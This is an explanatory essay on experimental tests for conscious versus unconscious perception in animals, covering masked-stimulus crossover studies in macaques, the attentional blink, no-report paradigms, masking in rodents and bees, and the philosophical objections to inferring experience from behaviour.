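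A person who presses a key for "seen" is also making a perceptual decision. But the person was asked about their experience and can usually describe it in other ways, so we have more reason to treat the key press as a report. The crows were rewarded only for being right about the square, so a crow that had both felt and unfelt information about it would get the most food by using both.

The monkeys with blindsight could locate a light, but they treated the trial as blank even though locating the light would have earned a reward. Allen-Hermanson finds this puzzling, and suggests that trying to see something consciously may suppress blindsight. Whatever the explanation, the result is evidence that information can guide one kind of response without being fully available for another, but it does not show that the second kind depends on experience.

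### Would a more flexible response be better evidence?

Masked stimuli seem to trigger only actions that people have already prepared, so Crump and Birch think a new or flexible response would be harder to explain as an unfelt decision. Someone who has been pressing a key for "seen" can switch to raising a hand as soon as you ask. To look for similar flexibility in a crow, an experimenter could train it to answer with head movements and then test whether it could answer in a way it had never practised.

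Researchers could also test the animal with a different sense from the one it used in training. In an experiment by Solvi, Al-Khudhairy and Chittka, bumblebees learned by sight alone whether a sphere or a cube brought a reward, then spent more time on that shape in the dark, where they could only use touch. Crump and Birch suggest asking an animal to report a stimulus in an unexpected sense like this. They would also find a rule more convincing if it required the animal to combine several features, such as colour and shape, than the crows' rule, which depended on a single grey square. The best evidence would come from a task that required the animal to combine information across time, features and senses.

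The speed of a response may also help. Prepared actions can be quick, while conscious responses are often slower and more varied. If an animal had both a fast, rigid way of responding and a slow, flexible one, this would be some evidence that it has both unconscious and conscious processing.

A flexible response would make it less likely that training had simply linked a movement to a stimulus, but the animal could still be using an unfelt representation in many ways. Whether flexibility is evidence of experience depends on whether awareness helps people to be flexible, and the human evidence is mixed, especially on combining information from different senses. Gutfreund would also object that even a more impressive ability does not show that the animal feels anything.

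One response seen in monkeys with blindsight may be more telling because it was not an answer to a yes-no question. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* (2021), monkeys moved their eyes around a screen to find a hidden area, and a visual cue appeared when they reached it. Cues on the impaired side still helped them learn where the area was, but the monkeys kept searching after those cues, whereas they stopped after cues on the good side. The researchers suggest that the monkeys were less confident they had found the area, and interpret this as a sign of impaired awareness. A weaker signal might also make an animal keep looking, whether or not it felt anything.

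If flexible behaviour did convince us that a crow consciously saw a square, recordings from its brain would add little to that conclusion. Crump and Birch argue that neural evidence can't replace behavioural evidence, because researchers need to know which behaviour indicates experience before they can tell which neurons are associated with it.

### Inferring perception without a report

No-report methods avoid asking the subject what it perceives. Researchers developed them partly because of a problem in human studies. If people press a button whenever they see something, brain activity that seems to go with seeing might come from deciding to press the button. With animals, these methods also remove the need to train a report.

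Many experiments that don't require reports use binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image. People usually see one image for a few seconds, then the other, though neither image changes. Frässle and colleagues tracked these switches using images of different brightness, so that pupil size depended on which image the person was seeing. They also used stripes moving in opposite directions, because the eyes automatically follow the stripes that the person sees. When people did not have to report the switches, much of the activity linked to them in the front of the brain disappeared.

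Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, used a task that many laboratory monkeys already know, which is to keep looking at a spot as it jumps around. They showed a face to one eye and an object, such as a taco, to the other, and gave each image its own spot in a different position. Someone who sees the face will usually see only the face's spot and look at it, so their eye movements indicate which image they are seeing.

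Six people followed the spots while pressing buttons to report what they saw. Their eye movements matched their button presses 93 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 86 to 98 per cent across individuals. Hesse and Tsao then tested two monkeys that had never been trained to report what they perceived. The monkeys learned the task within a day or two. Their eye movements suggested that each image typically dominated for about 7 seconds, compared with 8 to 10 seconds in people.

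While the monkeys did this, Hesse and Tsao recorded neurons in two brain areas that respond to faces. In one area, 57 per cent of the neurons that distinguished the face from the object also changed their activity in the expected direction when the monkey seemed to switch from seeing one to seeing the other. In the other area, 73 per cent did. These changes can't have come from a trained report, because the monkeys made none. The philosopher Ned Block points out that a bored monkey might still think about which image it is seeing, and so make a kind of internal report. Hesse and Tsao reply that chasing the spots would have kept the monkey busy.

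Even when the monkeys give no report, the method still depends on human reports. The only reason to think that an eye movement reveals what someone sees is that it matches what people say they see. Crump and Birch compare human report to a ladder that researchers kick away after using it. This works well for people, but monkeys can't tell us what they see, so applying the method to them means assuming that their eye movements are related to experience in the same way as ours.

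Even in people, an eye movement may track something that happens before experience. Crump and Birch compare such a movement to a barometer, which falls before a storm. During binocular rivalry, visual areas of the brain may settle on one of the two images and guide the eyes before that image becomes conscious. If an image becomes conscious only when a global workspace broadcasts it, an animal without a workspace could make the same eye movements and experience neither image.

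Some evidence suggests that eye movements don't always reflect what an animal experiences. Monkeys given low doses of ketamine, an anaesthetic that reduces their awareness, still automatically follow moving stripes with their eyes. Hesse and Tsao designed their task partly to avoid relying on such reflexes. But Yoshida and Isa's monkeys could also look accurately at a spot on their impaired side, and often treated the same spot as absent when they had the option. If those monkeys had blindsight, looking at a spot does not require seeing it consciously. Information about an image can also reach the brain areas that Hesse and Tsao recorded from when the monkey apparently isn't seeing it. From the activity of neurons there, a computer could identify which of two hidden images was present 74 per cent of the time.

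## What did the test with opposite effects find in monkeys?

In a test for a crossover effect, an animal tries to earn rewards, and the experimenter checks whether the same cue helps it in one condition and hinders it in another. The experimenter does not have to decide whether the animal's response counts as a report. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, looked for this effect in macaques. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this with an animal before.

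The researchers ran seven experiments, first establishing the effect in people with a familiar kind of task and a new one, then testing monkeys. Crump and Birch report in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals* that 145 people and four monkeys took part.

### One trial of each kind

In both tasks, a star appeared on one side of a screen, and the way to a reward was always on the other side.

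In the new task, people chose between two treasure chests, one of which held a reward. Suppose the star appears at the left chest. On a visible trial, it stays for 250 milliseconds, and someone who has worked out that the reward is in the chest without the star picks the one on the right. On a masked trial, the star lasts only 17 or 33 milliseconds, about one or two frames on an ordinary screen, and a mask follows. The person doesn't notice the star and has to guess. These guesses will be correct half the time if the star has no effect, and less often if it draws people towards the left chest.

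The other task measured how quickly subjects looked at an easily found target. Subjects began each trial looking at the centre of the screen. A star appeared on the left, either for 250 milliseconds or briefly with a mask, and then the target appeared on the right. A monkey earned its reward by looking at the target. In baseline trials, a star appeared on each side, which gave no clue to where the target would be. Two stars still signal that a target is coming, so this baseline helps to isolate the effect of the star's position.

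The gaze task is a variant of one devised by the psychologist Michael Posner, in which a flash appears on one side of a screen just before a target. Prasad and Mishra (2019) explain in *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues* that when the delay is short, usually under a tenth of a second, people respond faster if the target is on the same side as the flash. Subliminal flashes can also influence responses. Ben-Haim and colleagues always put the target on the opposite side, so being drawn to the flash was a disadvantage. Subjects could overcome it only by learning to treat the star as a sign to look to the other side.

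### Worse than guessing

*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (2021), a conference summary, reports the results of the choice task. The 36 people easily learned to pick the chest opposite a visible star. With masked stars, which they said they had not been aware of, they did significantly worse than chance (P = 0.021). Guessing alone would produce a result that extreme about one time in 50.

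The monkeys also learned the rule when they could see the star clearly. With masked stars, they chose correctly 43.5 per cent of the time and showed no sign of learning over hundreds of trials. Ben-Haim and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.00018 that guessing would produce such a result.

Over enough trials, a score of 43.5 per cent is hard to get by luck when guessing averages 50. In 800 trials, for example, a guesser would average 400 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(800 × ½ × ½), or about 14. A score of 43.5 per cent would be 348 correct, more than three and a half standard deviations below the average. The result for people is less secure, since its P value is more than a hundred times larger, and the argument from humans to monkeys depends on the human effect being real.

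In the gaze task, both people and monkeys looked at the target sooner than at baseline after a visible star on the opposite side, and later than at baseline after a masked one. Hampton describes the delay as slight, but it is in the direction expected if a flash attracts the viewer, and Ben-Haim and colleagues had predicted it.

We can use the monkeys' score in the choice task to estimate how strongly the masked star attracted them. Suppose that on a share *a* of trials the star draws the monkey to the wrong chest, on a share *r* the monkey uses the rule and gets it right, and on the rest it guesses. The proportion of correct choices is then:

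r + (1 − a − r)/2 = ½ + (r − a)/2

Setting this equal to 0.435 gives a − r = 0.13. If the monkeys never used the rule, the star misled them on 13 per cent of trials. If they used it on 5 per cent of trials, the star misled them on 18 per cent. So the low score alone doesn't show that the monkeys learned nothing from masked stars. Better evidence that they learned nothing is their lack of improvement over hundreds of trials, since they should have improved if they had slowly been picking up the rule.

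### Why a score below chance is informative

The masked symbols that people failed to learn from in Skora and colleagues' experiment had no measurable effect on anyone, so the brain may not have registered them in any useful way. The monkeys' errors rule out this explanation for the stars, at least in its simplest form, because a star that left no trace in a monkey's brain could not have drawn the monkey to the wrong chest. To be drawn to the star, the monkeys must have had information in some form about which side it was on. That was all they needed to apply the rule, but they did not learn to use it. The information might still have been too weak to learn from, a possibility that Ben-Haim and colleagues addressed with two control experiments on people.

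A score below chance also means the monkeys weren't just bored, tired or looking away, because they would then have guessed and been right about half the time.

However, the score does not show that the monkeys felt nothing when the star flashed. A monkey might have a faint experience of the star, too faint to learn from, and tend to go towards anything that flashes. It would then also choose the wrong chest too often. People said they had not been aware of the stars, which is evidence against this explanation in their case, although people can deny awareness because they are cautious about reporting it. For monkeys, the evidence is less direct. The stars lasted equally long for both species and had similar effects, so we might infer that the monkeys were unaware of them too.

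### What Ben-Haim and colleagues concluded

Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that monkeys have nonconscious processing as well as "functional human-like visual awareness". Functional awareness is whatever plays the same role in monkeys that awareness plays in people, such as letting them learn to resist a flash that draws their attention. This is closer to access consciousness than to experience.

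In their conference summary, they take the low scores as evidence of nonconscious processing, then infer that the monkeys' success with visible stars comes from conscious awareness, "or a similarly characterized processing mode". With that phrase, they allow that the second mode could resemble human awareness without being felt. But they also write that monkeys "may experience two modes of visual awareness", and that the results provide robust support for conscious awareness in an animal.

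The experiments support the weaker statement better. They show that monkeys, like people, respond in opposite ways to a clearly visible star and a masked one. Ben-Haim and colleagues infer experience from this by assuming that completely opposite patterns appear only when a creature has both conscious and nonconscious processing. The monkey data cannot establish that assumption, because two ways of processing could differ this much without either being felt.

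### Hampton's objections

Hampton calls the experiments clever and well conducted, but thinks that Ben-Haim and colleagues overstate what is special about them.

One objection is that the result is not a strict double dissociation, which requires two manipulations and two outcomes. Ben-Haim and colleagues, who use the term, varied only the duration of the star, and Hampton counts only one task, because the subject always has to go against the cue. The effect appeared with both chests and eye movements, so it is not peculiar to one kind of response, but testing both does not add a second manipulation. To show a strict double dissociation, an experimenter might look for one manipulation that stops monkeys from using the rule but leaves them attracted to a masked star, and another that removes the attraction but leaves their use of the rule intact.

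A single process can sometimes have opposite effects. In Posner's task, a flash attracts attention only briefly. Prasad and Mishra note that after a longer delay people respond more slowly on the side of the flash, which psychologists call inhibition of return. If the delay before the target was longer on visible trials than on masked ones, this reflex alone could speed up the eyes in one case and slow them down in the other. But it would explain the choice task less well, because people and monkeys learned to go against the visible star there, and a reflex would not have to be learned.

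Hampton also disputes the claim by Ben-Haim and colleagues that they "departed from all previous attempts to study consciousness". Hampton replies that there were close precedents, especially monkeys with blindsight. Others include memory dissociations in brain-damaged monkeys and similar findings in other animals. Brain damage is not essential, because with suitable displays healthy people and healthy monkeys also show a difference between detecting a stimulus and locating it. In 2014, Hampton, Andersen and Basile published one such study of monkeys.

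The precedents show that monkeys and people share more than one apparent division between conscious and unconscious processing, but they don't include quite the same result. In blindsight, one response works and another fails, whereas the masked star made the monkeys do worse than if they had ignored the screen and guessed. Ben-Haim and colleagues also did not need to damage the brain or train the monkeys to report whether a stimulus was present. Hampton accepts that they have found another strong parallel between humans and monkeys, but wants a theory of what consciousness does before counting such parallels as evidence of consciousness.

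### Missing the second of two targets

Masking changes what people notice by changing what is on the screen. Another method changes what people are attending to while the screen stays the same. People who are busy with one target often miss a second that appears within a few hundred milliseconds, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink.

Chinen, Kawabata and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccessible time to visual awareness during attentional blinks in macaques and humans*, tested it in people and in two Japanese macaques, a different species from the rhesus macaque. A patch of horizontal or vertical stripes appeared in the centre of the screen. On half the trials, a white disk flashed to the left 50 to 850 milliseconds later, followed by two masks. The monkeys held a bar, which they released and gripped again if they detected the disk. In some blocks, they only had to report the disk.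 In others, they also had to touch one of two other bars to show which way the stripes ran, and they got a drink only if both answers were right. People did the same tasks with a computer mouse.

An earlier experiment had found hints of an attentional blink in monkeys, but the monkeys only had to judge whether two stimuli matched. As Chinen and colleagues point out, a monkey that answered wrongly might have missed either stimulus. In their own double task, they counted answers about the disk only when the monkey had also answered correctly about the stripes, so they knew that it had processed the first target.

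Having to judge the stripes made monkeys worse at detecting the disk when it followed within 700 milliseconds, and people worse when it followed within 450. Monkeys did worst at a delay of 300 milliseconds and people at 150. Both did somewhat better at 50 milliseconds, the shortest delay, than at their worst delay. Similarly, in many human experiments, the blink often doesn't affect a second target that comes immediately after the first.

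Something about processing the first target seems to have interfered with the second for a limited time. The simplest alternative explanation, that doing two things is harder than doing one, doesn't fit the results well. The monkeys had to do two things at every delay, and at the longest delays they detected the disk about as well as when it was their only task.

According to a common theory of the blink, the brain processes both targets in an early stage, but a later stage can process only one at a time. If the second target arrives while that stage is busy, the person does not become aware of it. A 1996 paper by Luck, Vogel and Shapiro reported that people can still access the meaning of a missed word during the blink, even though they can't report it.

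Chinen and colleagues did not test whether a disk that a monkey missed had any effect on it, so nothing in its behaviour shows that it processed the missed disks. But the disk and its masks were the same whether or not the monkey had to judge the stripes, so a weaker stimulus can't explain why it missed more disks in the double task. In the star experiment, by contrast, we know that the monkeys processed the masked stars, but these were on the screen for a much shorter time than the visible ones.

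The blink experiment also depends on a trained response. Like the crows' head movements, releasing the bar when the disk is there could be a report of experience or an unfelt decision. And because the blink depends on attention, finding one in monkeys shows a limit on their attention, but not necessarily on their awareness.

### How similar is the timing?

The monkeys' blink was longer than the human one but had a similar shape. Chinen and colleagues tried several ways of transforming the human results to fit the monkeys' and found that stretching them in time worked best. They estimate that the later stage of processing is about 1.7 times slower in macaques. The difference was larger than the variation among people, since every person needed a smaller stretch than either monkey. The early stage does not seem to be slower in monkeys, because studies they cite found that the brain's early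 electrical responses came sooner in macaques than in humans.

This matters for the experiments with stars because Ben-Haim and colleagues used the same durations for both species. People said they were unaware of a masked star lasting 17 or 33 milliseconds, but a monkey's threshold might be different. If monkeys could consciously see such brief stars, their low scores would not be an example of unconscious perception. Chinen and colleagues cite two studies which found that masking has about the same time course in macaques and humans. This supports using the same durations, but only indirectly, because the studies did not test whether monkeys were aware of these stars, and the blink, another limit on what the two species can detect, does differ in timing between them.

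Chinen and colleagues studied only two monkeys, so they can't say how much the blink varies among macaques. They also caution that they tested only vision, so their results may not apply to hearing or other senses.

### Other species

Ben-Haim's group was already running the same experiments on dogs when the monkey results came out. Ben-Haim told Yale's student newspaper, in *Yale study explores visual consciousness in rhesus monkeys*, that the monkey results came first because the monkeys had learned the task quickly. As of late 2026, there seem to be no published results from the dogs and no replication of the crossover in any other species.

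Gutfreund would expect other animals to show at least part of the pattern. On this reading, the experiment contrasts an innate response, attending to a sudden flash, with a learned one, which an animal can use to override the first if the flash is noticeable enough. Many animals turn towards sudden flashes, so the harder part of the test for a new species may be learning to go the other way. If an animal never learned this with a visible star, an experimenter would have nothing to compare with its responses to a masked one.

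## Could a stronger signal, rather than awareness, explain the contrast?

The long star that helped the monkeys was also a stronger stimulus than the brief, masked one that misled them. Crump and Birch point out that a stronger signal may be easier to learn from. If so, the monkeys could have learned the rule from the long star and failed to learn it from the brief one without consciously seeing either.

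This signal-strength confound could undermine any test that makes a stimulus subliminal by weakening it. It can even produce a crossover if the cue has two effects that need different amounts of signal.

### A crossover without awareness

A sudden flash attracts attention. Prasad and Mishra trace research on this effect below the threshold of awareness to an experiment in which McCormick tested whether the attraction was automatic. A second effect depends on learning that the target will appear on the opposite side. In Gutfreund's interpretation, the star must enter working memory before this learning can override the attraction.

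Suppose, then, that a star affects an imaginary monkey in both ways at once. It attracts the monkey's eyes, which delays them on their way to the target, and it triggers the learned rule, which speeds them up. In this invented example, the numbers are changes in reaction time in milliseconds, so a positive number means a slower response:

| Time on screen | Attraction | Learned rule | Net effect |
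|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | +20 | −5 | +15 |
| 60 ms | +23 | −23 | 0 |
| 120 ms | +25 | −50 | −25 |
| 250 ms | +25 | −70 | −45 |

In the model, the briefest star attracts the eyes almost as strongly as the longest one but barely engages the rule, which the longest star engages fully. The monkey is therefore 15 milliseconds slower than usual after the briefest star and 45 milliseconds faster after the longest. The model produces this crossover without including experience, and an engineer could build a robot that worked the same way.

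Ben-Haim and colleagues describe their results as robust evidence for "two distinct modes of processing". The imaginary monkey also has two processes, but both run on every trial, and each gets gradually stronger as the star stays on longer. The monkey never switches from one way of perceiving the star to another.

The duration at which the star stops slowing the monkey down is not a threshold of perception either. If more training doubled the effect of the rule at every duration, a star lasting 60 milliseconds would speed the monkey up by 23 milliseconds. The star would then switch from slowing the monkey down to speeding it up somewhere between 25 and 60 milliseconds, even though the monkey saw no better than before.

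Nobody has shown that real monkeys work like this. Hampton asks of the original experiment why people should need consciousness just to look away from a star, when they can learn grammar and complex motor skills unconsciously. If signal strength is what matters, they don't need consciousness for this, only a clear signal, and awareness happens to come with it.

Masking can introduce other physical differences too. *Dissociating the capture of attention from saccade activation by subliminal abrupt onsets* describes an experiment in which people had to look either towards a target or to the opposite side. The effect of a visible cue reversed between the two tasks, while the effect of a subliminal cue did not. In the subliminal condition, something else also appeared suddenly on the side opposite the cue, and the experimenters acknowledge that this, rather than the lack of awareness, could have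 produced the difference.

### Telling people about the star

Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to rule out signal strength as the explanation with two further experiments on people, which Crump and Birch describe. In the first, people chose between the treasure chests with masked stars, and partway through, the experimenters told some of them that the stars were there. Many then reported seeing the stars, and they did nearly as well as people whose stars were clearly visible. The stars were as brief as before, so a stronger stimulus can't explain the improvement.

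In the second experiment, people knew from the start that the star would be on the wrong side. They chose the right chest more often than chance when they reported seeing the star, but when they did not, it still drew them to the wrong chest more often than chance. This rules out the idea that a masked star misleads people only because it is too weak to learn from, since these people had nothing to learn.

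The two experiments are good evidence that the strength of the stimulus on the screen does not explain the human results. But "signal strength" can also mean the strength of the brain's response, which neither experiment held constant. Crump and Birch note elsewhere in the same paper that differences in attention may explain why people see some masked stimuli and miss others. Telling people about the hidden star could have led them to look for it, and that attention could have strengthened the brain's response even though the display stayed the same.

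The second experiment has a similar problem, because the brain's response to the same star varies. The observer in the earlier signal detection example had a sensitivity of 1 and said "I saw it" only when the evidence exceeded 1.5. The evidence averages about 2.1 when this observer reports seeing the stimulus and about 0.5 when the observer denies seeing it. Sorting responses by what people say they saw therefore also sorts them by the strength of the internal signal. Comparing people who saw the star with people who didn't would have the same effect if some people are consistently better than others at seeing brief stimuli.

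In people, signal strength and awareness may not be rival explanations, because a strong enough response in the brain may be what makes someone aware of a star. People can also tell us when they are aware of it, so we can check that the two go together. A monkey can't tell us, so evidence that it had a strong internal signal would leave open whether it was aware of anything.

### Why the controls do not transfer to monkeys

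An experimenter can't tell a monkey that there are hidden stars, or ask it afterwards whether it saw one. A monkey could still do part of the second experiment, learning the rule from clearly visible stars and then seeing masked ones, so that it had nothing new to learn. But the experimenter would have no reports to divide the results by. Training the monkey to respond differently to "star" and "no star" would bring back the dispute about whether such a response is a report or an unfelt decision. Rewarding the monkey for finding brief stars might make it better at using them, but the experimenter couldn't then separate the effects of awareness, attention and practice.

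Ben-Haim and colleagues therefore argue by analogy that if signal strength doesn't explain the pattern in people, it probably doesn't explain it in monkeys, which are very like people. Crump and Birch find this persuasive, but only because human and macaque brains are so similar, and that similarity already makes it very likely that macaques are conscious. The analogy is much weaker for animals whose consciousness is more in doubt, such as bees, crabs and octopuses, because their brains are very different from ours.

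Some experiments control for signal strength within the same animal, as Yoshida and Isa did with the dim spot on their monkeys' good side. An experimenter might do something similar with the stars by showing a faint one for 250 milliseconds without a mask, and adjusting its contrast until a monkey could locate it only as well as a brief, masked one. If the monkey could use the rule with the faint star but not the masked one, a difference in strength would be a less likely explanation. But two signals that are equally easy to locate might still differ in ways that matter for learning.

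Another option is binocular rivalry, in which perception changes while the images stay the same. A difference between the two perceptions can't come from the strength of the images on the screen, but it could still come from the strength of their signals in the brain. Hesse and Tsao describe earlier experiments with monkeys in which about 20 per cent of cells in the primary visual cortex changed their activity with the image the monkey reported. The proportion was higher at later stages of visual processing.

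### Looking for the same threshold in many tasks

Crump and Birch propose a remedy that does not depend on resemblance to the human brain. An experimenter would vary the duration or contrast of a stimulus in small steps, rather than compare one very brief stimulus with one long one, and look for a sudden change in performance. If this happened at about 50 milliseconds in the task with stars, the experimenter would then test the animal on other abilities that researchers have linked to awareness in people, such as trace conditioning, reversal learning, learning across the senses, judging its own confidence and interpreting three-dimensional scenes. If performance on all of them also changed at about 50 milliseconds, this would be evidence of a subjective threshold in the animal.

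A sudden change in performance on one task would not rule out signal strength as the explanation, since that task might just need a certain amount of signal. But if strength were all that mattered, different tasks should have different thresholds. An animal might turn towards a light after 20 milliseconds, learn a reversed rule only after 60, and need 110 to connect the light with something that happens a second later.

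Thresholds on several tasks are unlikely to coincide by chance. Suppose there are five tasks, and each threshold could fall anywhere between 20 and 120 milliseconds, independently of the others. The chance that a given threshold falls within 5 milliseconds of the first is then roughly one in ten, so the chance that all four of the others do is roughly one in 10,000. Crump and Birch conclude that signal strength alone becomes a less plausible explanation as the tasks become more numerous and diverse.

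The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence. Below 50 milliseconds, the mask might erase the stimulus before the brain can do anything with it, and every task would then fail at the same point. To exclude this, the experimenter has to show that the animal can still do some things with the briefer stimulus. Birch asks for this pattern, saying that a mask should switch off the whole cluster of abilities associated with awareness but spare easier ones, such as delay conditioning and learning within a single sense. The crossover is useful here too, because if a star draws an animal to the wrong side, the mask can't have erased it.

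Birch also uses this pattern to answer the objection that nobody can check whether a mask has worked on an animal that doesn't talk. If the same mask disrupted trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and learning across the senses, but not simpler learning, that would be evidence both that the mask had hidden the stimulus from awareness and that these abilities depended on awareness. The reasoning is not circular, because the mask could easily have disrupted some of these abilities and not others. But it depends on human evidence that the abilities belong together, and some of that evidence is weak.

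Birch lists masking, distraction, the attentional blink and flash suppression as ways of producing unconscious perception. Using several of them would help separate the effects of awareness from those of signal strength, because distraction leaves the stimulus unchanged. If distracting an animal removed the same abilities as masking, a weaker stimulus could not be the whole explanation. But both methods might still weaken the brain's response, and distraction might affect learning directly.

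Signal strength could still explain a shared threshold. If the more demanding tasks all depend on working memory, and a signal needs a certain strength to enter it, those tasks might share a threshold for that reason. Crump and Birch could reply that giving a signal access to several abilities at once is what they mean by a distinctive kind of processing. Their test would then have detected a real feature of how the animal's mind is organised, one that the invented monkey with its two gradual effects lacks.

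If each ability instead improved at its own duration, from easiest to hardest, that would count against a second mode of processing, because we would have no reason to suppose that anything changed except the amount of information available. But this would not show that the animal felt nothing, since it might feel every stimulus that affected it.

In practice, the results might be hard to classify. Even if perception switches on suddenly, the point where it does so will vary from trial to trial, so averaging hundreds of trials will turn a sharp step into a slope. An experimenter would have to decide beforehand how steep a change must be to count as sudden, and how close two thresholds must be to count as the same.

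Trying this on people first would make sense, since they could also say what they saw. The evidence that Crump and Birch cite for the separate abilities comes from experiments with quite different stimuli, including moving lips, masked arrowheads, and tones followed by puffs of air. Those experiments show that awareness may help with each ability, but not that the abilities share a threshold. If the abilities don't share a threshold in people, the absence of a shared threshold in a bee would mean very little.

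### Masking rats and mice

To find such thresholds, researchers need a masking method that works reliably in the animal they are studying, and this has been difficult with rats. In *Human-like perceptual masking is difficult to observe in rats*, Dell, Arabzadeh and Price (2018) trained seven rats to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. Without a mask, the rats could do this even when the stripes appeared for only 16 milliseconds. A mask made them worse, but the size of the effect did not vary in any regular way with the gap between the stripes and the mask. People doing a similar task had trouble specifically when the gap was short.

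The rats' visual cortex seems to have responded more as expected. Using recordings from anaesthetised rats, Dell and colleagues calculated how well an observer could use the neurons' activity to tell the stripes apart, and predicted that a mask just before or after the stripes would make this harder. The mask did interfere with the neurons' activity, but the rats' choices did not clearly reflect this.

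The same researchers tried an easier task in *Differences in perceptual masking between humans and rats* (Dell, Arabzadeh and Price, 2019). Rats only had to detect stripes, which appeared either early or late in the trial. On some trials, a mask appeared 50 milliseconds after the scheduled start of the early stripes. The mask made all seven rats respond more often, even when there had been no stripes. This was a change in their criterion, which the experimenters could have mistaken for a change in what the rats saw if they had not corrected for it. After the correction, the mask did make the stripes harder to detect on average, but the effect was statistically significant in only three rats when each was analysed individually. Training each rat took between 52 and 106 days, and Dell and colleagues think the task was close to the limit of what the animals could do. Crump and Birch's remedy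 would require several such tasks.

Mice have given clearer results. In *Backward masking in mice requires visual cortex*, Gale, Strawder and colleagues (2021) flashed a striped patch and measured how well mice could report its location by turning a wheel. A mask strongly reduced their accuracy if it came within 50 milliseconds of the start of the flash. The Allen Institute's *Delving into the science of a mystifying optical illusion* describes this as the first demonstration of the illusion in mice. Sixteen people did the same task with a keyboard, and Medical Xpress (2023) reports that their results were very similar. People's ratings of how visible the patch was fell along with their performance, so in people, at least, the mask reduced awareness as well as accuracy.

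Tiny Blue Dot's *The Necessity of Visual Cortex for Backward Masking in Mice* reports that the researchers could also remove the mask's effect by silencing the visual cortex with light. If mice can locate a masked patch once the cortex is silent, the mask can't have erased all useful information about the patch at the eye. Activity in the cortex must have interfered with what remained.

This shows that masking can work in a rodent if the task is simple enough, but it does not yet answer the signal-strength objection. The mask made mice less accurate, as a weaker signal would, but it did not make the patch mislead them in the way that masked stars misled monkeys. Crump and Birch's illustration also uses 50 milliseconds, but as a made-up stimulus duration, whereas the figure for mice is a measured gap between the start of the patch and the start of the mask. The mice did only one task, so to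 look for a shared threshold, researchers would have to test whether the same gap affects other kinds of learning in mice.

### What bees can learn

Bees can do at least part of what the remedy requires. The clearest case is rapid reversal learning, in which an experimenter swaps which of two colours leads to nectar. Bees adapt well within 100 trials. Birch reports that bumblebees seem to get better at this over a series of reversals, as rats and pigeons do, while honeybees seem to get worse.

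The evidence on trace conditioning is less complete. Szyszka and colleagues found that honeybees could learn to expect sugar about five seconds after an odour. But it is hard to make an odour stop abruptly, so some of it may have lingered until the sugar arrived. The bees also showed no sign of learning how long the gap was, which Birch thinks is what depends on awareness in people. Bumblebees can learn intervals. Boisvert and Sherry gave them one drop of sugar and then another 6, 12 or 36 seconds later. The bees waited longer to put out their tongues when the interval was longer, on average for about a third of the interval. But this was not trace conditioning, because that has to begin with something neutral and sugar already matters to a bee.

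Bees can also use information from one sense in another. Besides the bumblebees that learned a shape by sight and then recognised it by touch, Birch describes an experiment by Lawson and colleagues in which bumblebees learned that scent arranged in a cross, or in a circle, led to a reward, and later preferred visual patterns of the same shape. Another study found no similar transfer between temperature and vision. Some of these connections may also be innate, in which case the results would not be examples of learning across the senses.

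Browning and Birch regard trace conditioning in honeybees as weak evidence of sentience by itself. Masking experiments could provide the missing comparison. Birch wrote in 2020 that the effect of masking on such abilities in bees was still unexplored, and in 2022 he and Crump still called such experiments a priority for future research.

Existing tasks would need some redesign. Two of the experiments used odours, which an experimenter can't flash for 50 milliseconds and then mask. Comparing thresholds would require the same kind of visual stimulus in every task. Reversal learning with colours would be the easiest place to start. An experimenter could also mask the sight of a sphere or a cube during training and test whether bees still recognised it by touch. In each case, some simpler response would also have to show that the masked stimulus had affected the bees.

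Even if this worked for bees, Crump and Birch doubt that it would work for snails, earthworms or sea slugs, which may not have enough of the relevant abilities. Such an animal could be sentient and still be unable to pass. If it could do only two of the tasks, and both had a threshold at 50 milliseconds, that would hardly be remarkable, because in the calculation above two thresholds would fall that close together by chance about one time in ten.

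## Could both kinds of processing be unfelt?

Suppose masking a stimulus removes several unrelated abilities at the same threshold, while the animal still responds to the stimulus in simpler ways, and an experimenter rules out signal strength as the explanation. We can then accept that the animal has two distinct modes of processing, but it might feel nothing in either.

Suppose a crab's brain has two systems. The first turns the crab towards any sudden flash. The second holds on to a stimulus for a few seconds, makes it available for learning, and can overrule the first. The crab will go towards a masked flash but learn to go away from a clearly visible one. Because a stimulus either gets into the second system or doesn't, every ability that needs that system will fail at the same point. These predictions are the same whether the crab feels nothing, feels only what enters the second system,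 or feels what happens in both.

To conclude that the crab experiences the visible flash, we need a premise linking the second system to experience. A strong premise is that no animal could have such a system without feeling anything. A weaker one is that such systems are more common among animals that feel. The weaker premise is enough to make the contrast evidence of experience, though not proof. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can justify either premise.

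### Is the argument circular?

Gutfreund argues that Ben-Haim and colleagues reason in a circle. They know that people are aware of stars shown for longer and unaware of stars shown briefly because people say so, and they find that monkeys respond as people do. To conclude that the monkeys are aware too, they have to assume that an animal that responds like a human also feels as a human does, which is what they set out to test. Gutfreund thinks a monkey could have learned to look away from the star without being aware of it, which would fit the data equally well.

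The argument isn't strictly circular, because you can think that similar behaviour in similar brains probably has similar causes without assuming that monkeys feel anything. Doctors reason this way when they use a blood test developed for adults on children, but they can check the test by looking for the disease in other ways. Nobody has another way to find out whether a monkey felt something. Gutfreund's real complaint is that the premise has no independent support, which is a bigger problem for crabs and bees than for monkeys, whose brains are so similar to ours.

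More generally, Gutfreund concludes that scientists can never answer the question of animal consciousness, because they can observe only behaviour and brains, and that they should therefore stay agnostic. Gutfreund still thinks it sensible to let our sense of kinship with animals guide how we treat them.

But we can't observe other people's experiences either, which is a problem for this conclusion. Gutfreund could answer that other people resemble us closely and can talk. But if similarity and testimony can justify a belief about an experience that nobody else can observe, then evidence can in principle support such beliefs. The question is then how much evidence remains when there is no testimony and the similarity is weaker.

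### What does consciousness do?

Hampton is also an agnostic, but thinks that a theory of what consciousness does for cognition could change this by showing that some behaviour can't occur without consciousness. Any animal that behaves that way would then have to be conscious. Hampton contrasts agnostics with "inclusivists", who infer consciousness whenever an animal behaves like a conscious human. An agnostic will ask why a cockroach has to feel fear to run from a shoe, when it only needs a circuit that detects where the shoe is coming from and moves the legs the other way.

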